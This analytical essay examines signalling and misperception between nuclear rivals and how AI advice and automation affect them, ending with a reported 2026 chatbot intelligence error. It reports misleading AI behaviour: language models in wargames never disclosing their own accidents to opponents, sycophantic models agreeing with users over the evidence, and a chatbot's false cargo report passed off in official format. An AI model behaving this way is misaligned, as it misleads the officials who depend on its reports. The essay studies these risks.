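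The surveys also examined only the target of the threat, so they can't show that a leader would accept the danger of an automated system for a small gain in leverage. The system in the scenario would be especially dangerous to own, since it would have to distinguish NATO aircraft attacking Russian troops from aircraft on patrol or in training. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz say the study found that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. But only Study 1, which used the strongest wording, found both effects.

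## Signals of intent between adversaries

A government facing a threat must judge from its rival's words and actions whether the rival means it. Signalling is a state's attempt to convey private information, which the other side can't observe directly, such as its resolve or how well its weapons work.

### Why rational states can still fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war is costly and there should almost always be a settlement that both sides would prefer. He imagines two states dividing $100. They can instead fight, at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both would do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

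Adversaries may miss these bargains because each has private information. If each side is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to lie. A weak state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and a strong one may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. Before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately, but Japan could hardly have told Russia this without ruining the plan.

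In Fearon's model, an announcement has no effect if a state loses nothing by making it. If a rival demanded less whenever a state called an interest vital, the state would call all its interests vital, and the rival would start ignoring such claims. Something like this happened in July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, the German chancellor was hiding how strongly he supported Austria, so Britain may not have seen the need for a sterner warning until late in the crisis.

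Better signals would not prevent every war between rational states. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that a state may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep a bargain once it becomes stronger. A state about to gain a large military lead in AI would have this problem even if its rival could read its intentions perfectly.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal conveys intent because a state with different intentions would find it too expensive or risky to send. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A state sinks costs when it incurs them in advance, for example by mobilising troops. Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that will hurt them later if they back down, such as a public vow.

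Suppose a disputed port is worth 20 to a resolute state and 5 to an irresolute one, and the rival will give up the port if it thinks the state is resolute. If a state loses 8 by mobilising, a resolute state that mobilises and gets the port gains 12 overall, while an irresolute one would lose 3. Only the resolute state mobilises, so the rival can treat mobilisation as a credible sign of resolve.

The leader could instead make a vow that he would lose 8 by breaking. He loses nothing if the rival gives way, so both an honest leader and a bluffer lose less by making a vow than by mobilising. An irresolute leader will avoid making the vow only if he expects the rival to resist more than 5/13 of the time, or about 38%. The vow is therefore informative only if there is a real chance that the rival will resist a leader who means it. Similarly, in Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying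 their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

In Fearon's model, nobody bluffs with either kind of signal, though he admits that real leaders sometimes do. Mobilisation costs money whether or not war follows, but it also makes the state more likely to win a war, and *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) shows that bluffing becomes possible when a model includes both effects. Sending submarines to sea during a nuclear alert is likewise expensive and also makes them harder to destroy, so a rival can't treat the alert purely as a message.

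### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

The best-known way for leaders to tie their hands is through audience costs, the political damage they suffer at home if they make a threat and then back down. Fearon argued in 1994 that these costs give democracies an advantage in crises because voters can remove a leader who bluffs. One of his examples was President Kennedy's televised speech announcing the blockade of Cuba.

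*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) finds hardly any audience costs in crises since 1945. Leaders prefer vague threats that leave them a way out. Voters care more about a policy's results than about whether the leader kept his word, and they may resent a national humiliation whether or not he made a threat. Authoritarian rulers who are threatened don't seem to reason as the theory predicts. Khrushchev, for example, behaved in 1962 as though he did not understand the audience costs that Kennedy had supposedly created for himself.

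Audience costs could still matter even if historians find few leaders whom voters punished for empty threats, because leaders who fear that punishment may avoid making such threats. In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) defended the theory against a similar historical critique, arguing that the critique ignored later versions of the theory and that many of its cases were unpersuasive.

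Experiments avoid the selection problem. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans about an invented dispute in 2035 over an American base abroad. In some versions, a foreign leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while in others he made no threat. The empty threat made respondents 28.6 percentage points less likely to think his own people would approve of him. The drop was 27.1 points when he led a democracy and 30.0 when he led a dictatorship, but the difference was not statistically significant. Before respondents learned that he had backed down, the threat had made them more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 points for the democracy and 23.7 for the dictatorship.

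The experiment shows that people on the receiving end can understand audience costs when asked about them directly. It doesn't show that they would think of them unprompted in a crisis, or that a loss of approval would be enough to change what a leader does. It also weakens the claim that democracies have a special advantage. Takei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on sunk costs, by Kai Quek, in which resolute players paid more to signal their resolve but the receivers did not find their threats any more credible. A signal can meet every theoretical condition and still fail because the receiver doesn't recognize it as a signal.

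### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis examined how states interpret each other's behavior and distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic note or the recall of an ambassador. A dishonest state can send one as easily as an honest state can. An index is something that observers believe is tied to the sender's real abilities or intentions, such as the number of its missile silos or an order it did not expect anyone to intercept.

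An index is reliable only if that belief is correct. A government that knows its telephones are tapped can stage a conversation for the listener, which turns the index into a signal without the listener realising it.

AI could make some indices more useful and others worthless, generally favouring evidence of large physical activity over words, pictures or sound. Software can compare fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and traffic around hundreds of bases, and a state would find it hard to fake all of these at once. A recording of a general's voice used to be fairly good evidence that he had spoken, but a forger can now produce a fake one in minutes.

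### What an alert reveals when software may have caused it

An observer can infer a government's intentions from even a genuine physical act only if the government chose it. If an aggressive state chooses to raise the alert level of its forces in 80% of crises and a defensive state does so in 20%, an alert is four times as likely from the aggressive state. An observer who thought both kinds of state equally likely before seeing an alert should then put the chance that the state is aggressive at 80%.

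Suppose software determines the alert level in 30% of crises, and raises it half the time whatever the government intends. The aggressive state then goes on alert in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of crises, and the defensive state in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 29%. The ratio of the two rates falls to about 2.4, and the observer's estimate of the chance of aggression falls to 71%.

Restraint loses just as much of its meaning. When people make every decision, a state that stays off alert is four times as likely to be defensive. With the software, the ratio again falls to about 2.4. The result differs if the software leans one way:

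| Who determines the alert level | How strongly an alert favours aggression | How strongly staying off alert favours defence |
|---|---|---|
| People, always | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Software in 30% of crises, raising the level half the time | 2.4 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Software in 30% of crises, always raising the level | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Software in 30% of crises, never raising the level | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

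Software designed to be very cautious leaves threats as informative as before but makes restraint less reassuring, because the rival can't tell whether a leader chose to hold back. This is a drawback because restraint is already hard to signal. A state that is ready to fight gives up little by vowing to do so, but one that wants to prove it is peaceful usually has to give up something it would need if its rival attacked.

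A state could repeat a signal to make up for the lost information. Two independent moves by people would favour aggression by 16 to 1. With the software in the second row of the table, two moves would favour it by only 6 to 1, and a third would raise that to about 15 to 1. But each extra show of resolve adds danger in a crisis, and the moves may not be independent, since a fault that puts one squadron on alert may do the same to another.

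The example assumes that the software's behaviour does not depend on what the government wants. That is reasonable for faults and behaviour that the designers did not foresee, but less so for settings that leaders choose. If an aggressive government tuned its software to go on alert in 80% of crises and a defensive one tuned it to do so in 20%, an alert would be as informative as before.

The observer also has to know that software is involved. An observer who assumes that people made every decision will still treat an alert as 4-to-1 evidence of intent, and so will be too alarmed by an alert and too reassured by its absence.

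### Telling a malfunction from a choice

If a Chinese uncrewed vessel rams an American destroyer, American officials will want to know who deployed the vessel and who ordered the deployment. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides attribution into three levels for cyber operations that an AI system starts. Technical attribution establishes which state's system acted, using evidence such as fingerprints in the code. Operational attribution identifies who deployed the system, and command attribution identifies who ordered the deployment. A finding at one level does not imply a finding at another.

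The scheme works equally well for the collision. Wreckage might settle the technical question within hours, but it could remain unclear for months whether anyone in Beijing wanted the collision, which is the question that matters for escalation. The framework is meant to give tribunals and treaty bodies evidence for assigning responsibility, and they can wait for it, but a president with a damaged ship and an angry Congress may not be able to.

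China could say that the collision was a malfunction, but by Fearon's reasoning this is cheap talk, because a government that had ordered the ramming would say the same. China would be more convincing if it kept its other vessels of that type in port, since a state planning further attacks would need them. After its missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, India called the launch accidental and later dismissed three air force officers. The dismissals were a costly signal that nobody in authority had wanted the launch. It's less obvious what a government could do to software to the same effect.

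Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft, than after a similar human error. They may want to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. If leaders would react the same way, governments have a reason to keep people in charge of weapons near a rival's forces, but also a reason to falsely blame an officer for a software error.

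AI advisers might not handle accidents better than human leaders do. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of nuclear states, and accidents could escalate a crisis further than a model intended. At least one such accident occurred in 18 of 21 games. Each model was told privately about its own accidents and prompted to consider explaining them to its opponent, but none ever did. In one game, GPT-5.2 attributed a rival's accident to the rival's unreliable character and did not consider a mechanical failure. These results concern models, not human leaders, who have sometimes apologised quickly. But they suggest a government would be unwise to let software explain an accident without checking what it wrote.

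### Rivals with different ideas of deterrence

A deliberate and authentic signal can still fail if the two sides don't mean the same thing by deterrence. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) examines the Russian term *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, which is usually translated as "strategic deterrence", although "restraining" or "holding back" is closer. In the West, deterrence centres on a threat to respond if the adversary acts. The Russian concept includes acting beforehand to limit what the adversary can do, in peace as well as war, and it combines nuclear forces with conventional weapons, diplomacy and information operations. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also aims to keep the adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of any retaliation.

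Suppose Russia disperses missiles and jams satellite links early in a crisis to persuade NATO to stay out. Russian officers may see this as deterrence, but NATO officers who expect deterrence to consist of threats held in reserve may think an attack has begun.

Some Western specialists have made this kind of mistake by assuming that Russia wanted low-yield nuclear weapons to exploit a gap in the American arsenal. Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, whom Zatsepina cites, found no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. They say Russian planners count on the United States having less at stake in a distant regional war. The two explanations call for different responses, because filling a gap in the arsenal would do little to change how much Americans care about the region.

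Zatsepina argues that AI would make these misreadings more likely. For example, if Western analysts have labelled past Russian exercises according to Western ideas of what precedes an attack, a classifier trained on those labels will learn those ideas. It will then apply them faster and more consistently than any analyst, and an officer who sees only the score may not realise that it depends on a disputed theory.

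Russian military thought includes "reflexive control", which means leading an opponent towards a choice by shaping the information it relies on. This requires knowing how the opponent reasons. If Russia learned which indicators an American AI system weighed most heavily, it could supply or suppress them, and the United States might do the same to a Russian system.

Zatsepina's evidence is conceptual. It comes from doctrine and official statements, and she makes no claim about what AI Russia has put into its nuclear decision-making. She also does not show that software misreads Russian signals more often than human analysts do, and the analysts' record is poor. AI could also help a government avoid misreadings by interpreting the same Russian move under both ideas of deterrence and showing leaders where the interpretations differ, which few human staffs have time to do in a crisis.

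This would need separate work for each rival. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2025) published an article questioning whether China will behave like Russia in nuclear matters merely because their interests and arsenal sizes are converging. The article quotes a warning that Western scholars often assume that strategic theory is universal. People and software also have far less experience of nuclear crises with China to learn from.

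### Fabricated media in a crisis

In March 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and he answered it the same day with a video of his own. Forgers can now make much better fakes. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article in which Erin Dumbacher warns that convincing fakes combined with automated early warning could lead to fatal mistakes.

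A fake recording wouldn't trigger warning satellites, so it would probably do its damage indirectly, by changing how leaders interpret an alarm. Even if a frightened leader only partly believed a recording of a rival ordering its missile crews to prepare, it might raise his estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In the earlier warning example, that change raised the probability that an alarm was real from 50% to 91%.

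Fakes could also interfere with audience costs. If a forger released a video of a leader vowing to fight, a rival might conclude that the leader could no longer easily back down. A leader who really had made such a vow could later call the recording a fake and escape punishment for breaking his word. As more people learn how good forgeries are, genuine recordings will persuade fewer of them.

Governments are better protected from fake statements than the public is, because they don't have to learn each other's positions from the internet. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and digital signatures can confirm that a message came from the other government and wasn't altered, though not that it is true. Leaders must also use the hotline before they respond, and a fake may put them under public pressure to respond at once.

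### Showing a rival what software will do

CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, asks how governments and companies could use costly signals to reveal their intentions in AI. It describes four mechanisms:

- **Tying hands:** making public commitments, such as national policies on military AI or votes in international bodies.
- **Sunk costs:** paying from the start, for example by building large facilities to test AI systems.
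- **Installment costs:** accepting a price that continues into the future, such as lasting verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres.
- **Reducible costs:** paying now for something that may later pay for itself, such as AI models whose workings people can interpret.

Some signals would reveal much more about intentions than others. A test facility is expensive, but an aggressive state needs reliable weapons as much as a peaceful one does, so building one does little to distinguish them. Lasting checks on data centres are a better signal because they would most burden a state with something to hide. A policy statement constrains a government only if somebody would notice a breach and punish it, and it is hard to see who would do that for software inside a secret military system.

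Letting a rival inspect a targeting program would carry the same risk of deception as revealing how an automated launch system works, and it might prove little. Neither reading a neural network's code nor watching a demonstration would reveal how it would behave in a war, and the owner could replace the program soon afterward.

Some capabilities would also lose their value if a state revealed them. If the United States could track Chinese submarines with new software and told China so to gain leverage, China would change its patrols. The United States would have reason to keep quiet, as Japan did in 1904, and China would have to guess whether its submarines could be tracked. CSET advises governments to consider whether, how and through which channels to reveal a capability. This advice is useful for a capability that keeps its value once revealed, such as a large fleet of interceptors.

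Signals can also be unintentional. Private companies lead much of the work on AI, and CSET warns that their interests may conflict with those of their home state. Beijing might mistake an American company's contract or product launch for US government policy.

States can avoid part of the problem by limiting hardware instead of code. A patrol boat without weapons can't open fire whatever its software does, and a rival has a better chance of checking for a gun than an algorithm. Software alone also can't launch a missile that requires two people to turn keys by hand, although outsiders would find this requirement much harder to verify.

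### The case that AI makes reassurance easier

The arguments so far mostly concern how AI weakens signals, but AI could also give states better evidence about each other. Zatsepina cites several writers who think so. According to a RAND Europe study, faster and more accurate analysis should make leaders less likely to misread an adversary's actions. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler suggest that AI could help diplomats explore more scenarios and understand a rival's motives and red lines. Niklas Schörnig thinks it could help verify arms control agreements.

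Zatsepina replies that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals lack. This is a good objection to systems that rivals would have to run together, but a weaker one to surveillance, because a state can analyse its own satellite images without anyone's permission.

The possible gain in credibility is large. Suppose Russia says its mobile launchers are in their garrisons, and American monitoring wrongly reports movement 5% of the time when this is true. If the monitoring would catch a secret dispersal only half the time, a report of no movement favours the Russian claim by 0.95 to 0.5, or about 2 to 1. If better software raised the detection rate to 90%, the same report would favour the claim by 0.95 to 0.1, or almost 10 to 1. Russia's restraint would become a better index of its intent without Russia having to do anything new.

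Deception would reduce the gain, since a state could leave decoys in the garrisons while the real launchers drove away. A more serious problem is that monitoring good enough to reassure one side may frighten the other. If software can confirm where the launchers are, an attacker can use it to target them. Cameras at the garrison gates would provide much of the same reassurance and help an attacker less, since the launchers' owner could switch them off in a war. But launchers in a known garrison are easy targets, so a state that fears a first strike will want to move them out, at the time when its rival most needs reassurance that they are staying.

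## Misreading the adversary with AI advice

Better monitoring can locate a rival's launchers, but it can't reveal why they moved. Governments can misperceive a rival's intent, which is what it wants or plans to do, or they can miscalculate, by misjudging what the rival can do or how likely a risky step is to end in disaster. In the first-strike model, a leader who misperceives intent has the wrong value for q, the chance that the enemy will attack, while one who misjudges the two sides' weapons has the wrong value for L, the loss he would suffer even if he struck first.

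During the Cold War, American leaders misjudged both what their adversaries would do and what forces they had. In the autumn of 1950 they sent troops through North Korea towards the Chinese border, expecting China to stay out of the war, and China attacked with hundreds of thousands of men. In October 1962 the CIA estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000, and they had short-range nuclear warheads that American intelligence had not found.

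Better sensors would have helped more in Cuba than in Korea, because Chinese leaders were still arguing in October 1950 about whether to fight, so there was no decision yet for sensors to detect.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis compared two theories of how a hostile relationship gets worse.

| | Deterrence model | Spiral model |
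|---|---|---|
| What the rival wants | To expand | To be safe |
| Effect of threats and new weapons | The rival backs down | The rival becomes more afraid and arms itself |
| Effect of concessions | The rival demands more | The rival relaxes |
| Usual example | Germany in the 1930s | Europe before 1914 |

The two models imply opposite policies, and choosing the wrong one makes matters worse. Suppose that firmness does a government 10 units of harm if its rival is aggressive and 30 if the rival is frightened, while conciliation does 100 if the rival is aggressive and none if it is frightened. If *a* is the chance that the rival is aggressive, firmness does less expected harm when 10*a* + 30(1 − *a*) is less than 100*a*, or when *a* is above 25%. A government could therefore reasonably stand firm even if it thought the rival was probably frightened. But if firmness might drive a frightened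 nuclear state to war, raising the harm in that case from 30 to 100, the threshold rises to about 53%.

Jervis thought hawks and doves disagreed less about general theory than about the particular rival. Most people accept that some states are aggressive and others are afraid. They argue about which kind the Soviet Union was, and the evidence seldom settles it, because both kinds build weapons and make threats.

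Leaders who start with the wrong model of a rival tend to keep it. Jervis found that people fit new information to what they already believe. He thought this could be rational, since nobody can interpret evidence without prior beliefs, and scientists also set aside odd results that conflict with a good theory. But people do it more readily than they realise. They also overestimate how planned and centralised a rival's actions are, and assume their own peaceful intentions are obvious. After China entered the Korean War, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, insisted that the Chinese could have had no reason to feel threatened.

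That last assumption can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an aggressive rival would arm in response to American firmness 90% of the time, and a frightened one 80% of the time. An American official who began with even odds should then put the chance of aggression at 53% after seeing the rival arm. If he instead assumes that an unaggressive rival would have nothing to fear from America, and so would arm only 20% of the time, he will put the chance at 82%. The rival's officials can make the same mistake about the American response.

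### RYAN and Able Archer

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced an intelligence programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It was meant to detect American preparations for a first strike by collecting and measuring signs of them.

The programme included a computer model. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence, described it in a secret 1990 study that the government released in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into one score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Soviet experts thought their country would be safe at 60 or above. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

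The score measured relative strength, which is weak evidence of intent. It could serve as a warning of attack only if the reader assumed that the United States would strike once it was far enough ahead. Soviet leaders who remembered the German surprise attack of 1941 found that easy to believe. The Soviet economy was stagnating, so the score would probably have fallen whatever the United States was planning. A leader who trusted the model could therefore mistake his own country's decline for a growing American threat.

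KGB officers abroad supplied the other part of the evidence. Moscow told them to watch for signs such as lights on late in government offices and blood drives. A later list had 292 indicators. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then became more worried and asked for more.

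If each of 292 indicators looked suspicious on 5% of ordinary days, the list would produce about 15 warnings a day even in complete peace. Headquarters could know that this was normal only if it had years of complete records, including the nights when the lights were off. If it received only the alarming reports and rebuked officers who sent too few, the number of warnings could double even if nothing changed in London. Almost nothing an officer could report would have counted as evidence against an attack.

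In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a regular exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new message formats and simulated a move through the alert levels. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland raised their alert, and American documents released in 2021 describe Soviet orders to load aircraft with nuclear bombs. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US air forces in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response.

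Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger, and Nate Jones, who collected many of the documents, considers the danger real. A May 1984 American intelligence estimate had concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses Eastern bloc archives to argue that Soviet officials knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYAN was far from a working system in 1983. The Warsaw Pact also had a spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, who reported no preparations for an attack.

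The documents released in 2021 strengthen the case that some Soviet units took serious precautions, but they do not show that the Politburo expected an attack. Cautious commanders would probably also order alerts during a large enemy exercise. RYAN is therefore good evidence that a government can build a warning system that is almost bound to confirm its fears, but much weaker evidence that such a system nearly caused a war. A modern version could fix one flaw by keeping complete records and learning what an ordinary night looks like, but it would not correct the assumption that a stronger America would attack.

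### When people trust the machine

RYAN's officers distrusted the reports they sent, but the more common worry about AI advice is that people will trust it too much. Automation bias leads people to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to follow the machine's advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested students on a simulated flight task, with and without an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who worked without one. Many also followed a wrong instruction from the aid even though their instruments were correct.

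Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Respondents looked briefly at pictures of aircraft, decided whether each was friendly or hostile, and could then change their answer after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how much a person trusted AI in general, and how competent the adviser was said to be.

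This suggests that a short course on AI could leave an official more gullible than no course at all. But Horowitz and Kahn could not randomly assign people's knowledge of AI, so the curve may partly reflect other differences between people who know more about AI and people who know less. The respondents were also members of the public, who may behave differently from trained officers. Advice about an adversary's intentions is probably also harder to use well than advice about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. An aircraft's identity can be checked, but a leader may never learn what a rival intended, and so will have few chances to discover how far to trust the adviser.

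Evidence from war is less controlled. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites *+972 Magazine*'s reporting that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that up to 10% of its identifications were wrong. Time pressure and permissive orders may explain this just as well as trust in the machine does.

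### Bad answers that look good

A language model's assessment of an adversary depends on what people have written about that adversary. China's internal deliberations are secret, but there are many American articles about Chinese intentions. If an American official asks a model why China has moved its missiles, it may largely repeat what American analysts would have said. Asking several models would add little if they were all trained on the same articles. A Chinese official might get the opposite bias from a Chinese model. Each government would then receive advice that described its own moves as defensive and its rival's as aggressive. This is the misperception at the center of the spiral model, and the advice would make both sides more confident in it. Public evidence does not show this happening inside any government.

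Language models can also hallucinate, producing false statements that read like true ones. The Arms Control Association notes that AI systems are well known for sounding confident when they are wrong, and Shanahan warns that using AI throughout nuclear command and surrounding systems could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. In Jervis's terms, a clear and properly formatted intelligence report used to be an index of a trained person's work. A program can now produce such a report in seconds, so clarity and formatting are no longer good evidence that anybody checked the contents.

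Models may also agree with their user, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found it in all of them. One cause was that developers trained the models partly on human ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that matches their view to a correct one. Those models are obsolete, and developers have since worked on the problem, but people still like answers that agree with them.

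Suppose an unbiased model would label a rival's move hostile in 80% of cases where it was hostile and 20% of cases where it wasn't. A "hostile" label would then favour hostility by 4 to 1. Now suppose an official reveals that he suspects hostility when he asks, and half the time the model repeats his suspicion regardless of the evidence. It will label the move hostile in 90% of the hostile cases and 60% of the others, so the label will favour hostility by only 1.5 to 1. An answer of "not hostile" is still 4-to-1 evidence against hostility, because the model's bias towards agreement can't explain it. The official should therefore be most attentive when the model's answer contradicts his suspicion, although he will also be most tempted to rephrase the question then.

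### The case for an AI adviser

Human advisers flatter leaders too. The American psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" for the tendency of close groups to suppress doubts to preserve agreement. One of his examples was the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, doubted the plan and later regretted keeping quiet in the meetings. A program has no career to protect, and officials could tell it to argue first that the rival is frightened and then that the rival is aggressive, and to list the evidence that would separate the two. This resembles Jervis's advice that decision-makers should state their assumptions openly and consider what would prove them wrong.

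*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) makes a more ambitious case. Robert Peters, who directs a national security centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, rejects any AI authority over nuclear use or targeting. But he wants the Pentagon to use models of Chinese decision-making to estimate how China would respond to American strikes. The models would include profiles of individual leaders, China's assumed objectives, the forces on each side and how much each side thinks it has at stake. If a president ordered a nuclear strike in reply to a Chinese one, commanders could also use the models to estimate which option was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to provoke a full-scale response.

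Peters illustrates this with a hypothetical conventional American attack that destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan. In his invented figures, a planner using the model might see a 68% chance that China would respond with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that it would do nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii.

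Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary's responses better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That is right, but it would be very hard to find out whether AI predicts better. Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts, so they can check whether it rains about 10% of the time when they forecast a 10% chance. There is no such record for bombing Hainan, and no government could repeat the attack to see whether China used nuclear weapons one time in eight. Small errors could also reverse a decision. In the earlier brinkmanship example, a state with a stake of 10 and a war loss of 1,000 could accept a risk of just under 1%, so an error of two percentage points could be enough.

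The Pentagon could test such a model on common events, such as China's responses to naval patrols or sanctions. A good record would be a reason to take the model seriously, although it might not carry over to a war. The model could also be useful without giving percentages. Peters does not mention that Hainan has a base for China's ballistic missile submarines. A warning that the attack might look like the start of a campaign against China's nuclear deterrent would help more than the 10% figure.

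AI could widen a leader's options in the same way, by suggesting moves that a tired staff had missed. The Arms Control Association expects the opposite, that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus that leave out creative solutions. Both are possible, and much depends on when staff consult the program. Kennedy's advisers in 1962 began by concentrating on air strikes and took several days to settle on a blockade. Staff who start from a program's list may never look beyond it, but they can add to it if they have first written down their own options.

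Counterarguments from a machine may also have less effect than dissent from a colleague. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, people who sincerely disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. A program that produces counterarguments on request is more like an assigned devil's advocate than a sincere dissenter.

### The Chinese ship

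On 18 September 2026 CNN reported the most serious known intelligence error involving a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept the ship.

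*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives CNN's account of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals), and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI rewrite the findings in the usual format of an intelligence report, which apparently made the error look like ordinary analysis. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the mistake and called the operation off.

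Some details are better supported than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the paragraphs in which CNN attributes them.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of those sources |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
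| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| The ship's real cargo | CNN could not determine it |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system | CNN could not establish it |

No official has publicly confirmed any of this. Schuler notes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. Other outlets repeated CNN's story, so their articles do not independently confirm it.

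A few days later three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that their letter relied on public accounts and that the material they released did not independently establish the failures. The senators referred only to a "potential AI-hallucination". The Pentagon does not appear to have replied publicly. In China, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted analysts who called for joint safeguards against technical failures, but it did not quote any government statement.

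If CNN's account is accurate, its clearest lesson is about fluent but false AI output. Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias, which may be true of the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's identification. Automation bias explains less about the officers who received the report. They may not have known that AI had produced it, in which case they were trusting a colleague and the report's format. Shanahan had warned in 2025 that text from an AI office assistant could pass unmarked into an official assessment. A label on the report and a link from each claim to the original manifest or intercept might have exposed the error much sooner. Schuler reports that American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

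Nobody outside the investigation, if there is one, knows what the analyst asked or why the chatbot answered as it did, so the case does not illustrate sycophancy or biased training data. No sensor gave a false alarm, and no machine acted on its own or left people too little time to check. The mistake was about cargo, and only indirectly about China's intentions. The other failure that the senators cited was the American bombing of an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war, which killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating attributes the strike to outdated data in the targeting system, although AI's role is still in question. Better language models would hallucinate less, but they would not correct outdated targeting data. Shanahan told the *Los Angeles Times*, as quoted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that a command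 has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, which applies to both kinds of error.

One case also cannot show that AI makes such errors more common. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who helped run the wargame on cyber vulnerabilities, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

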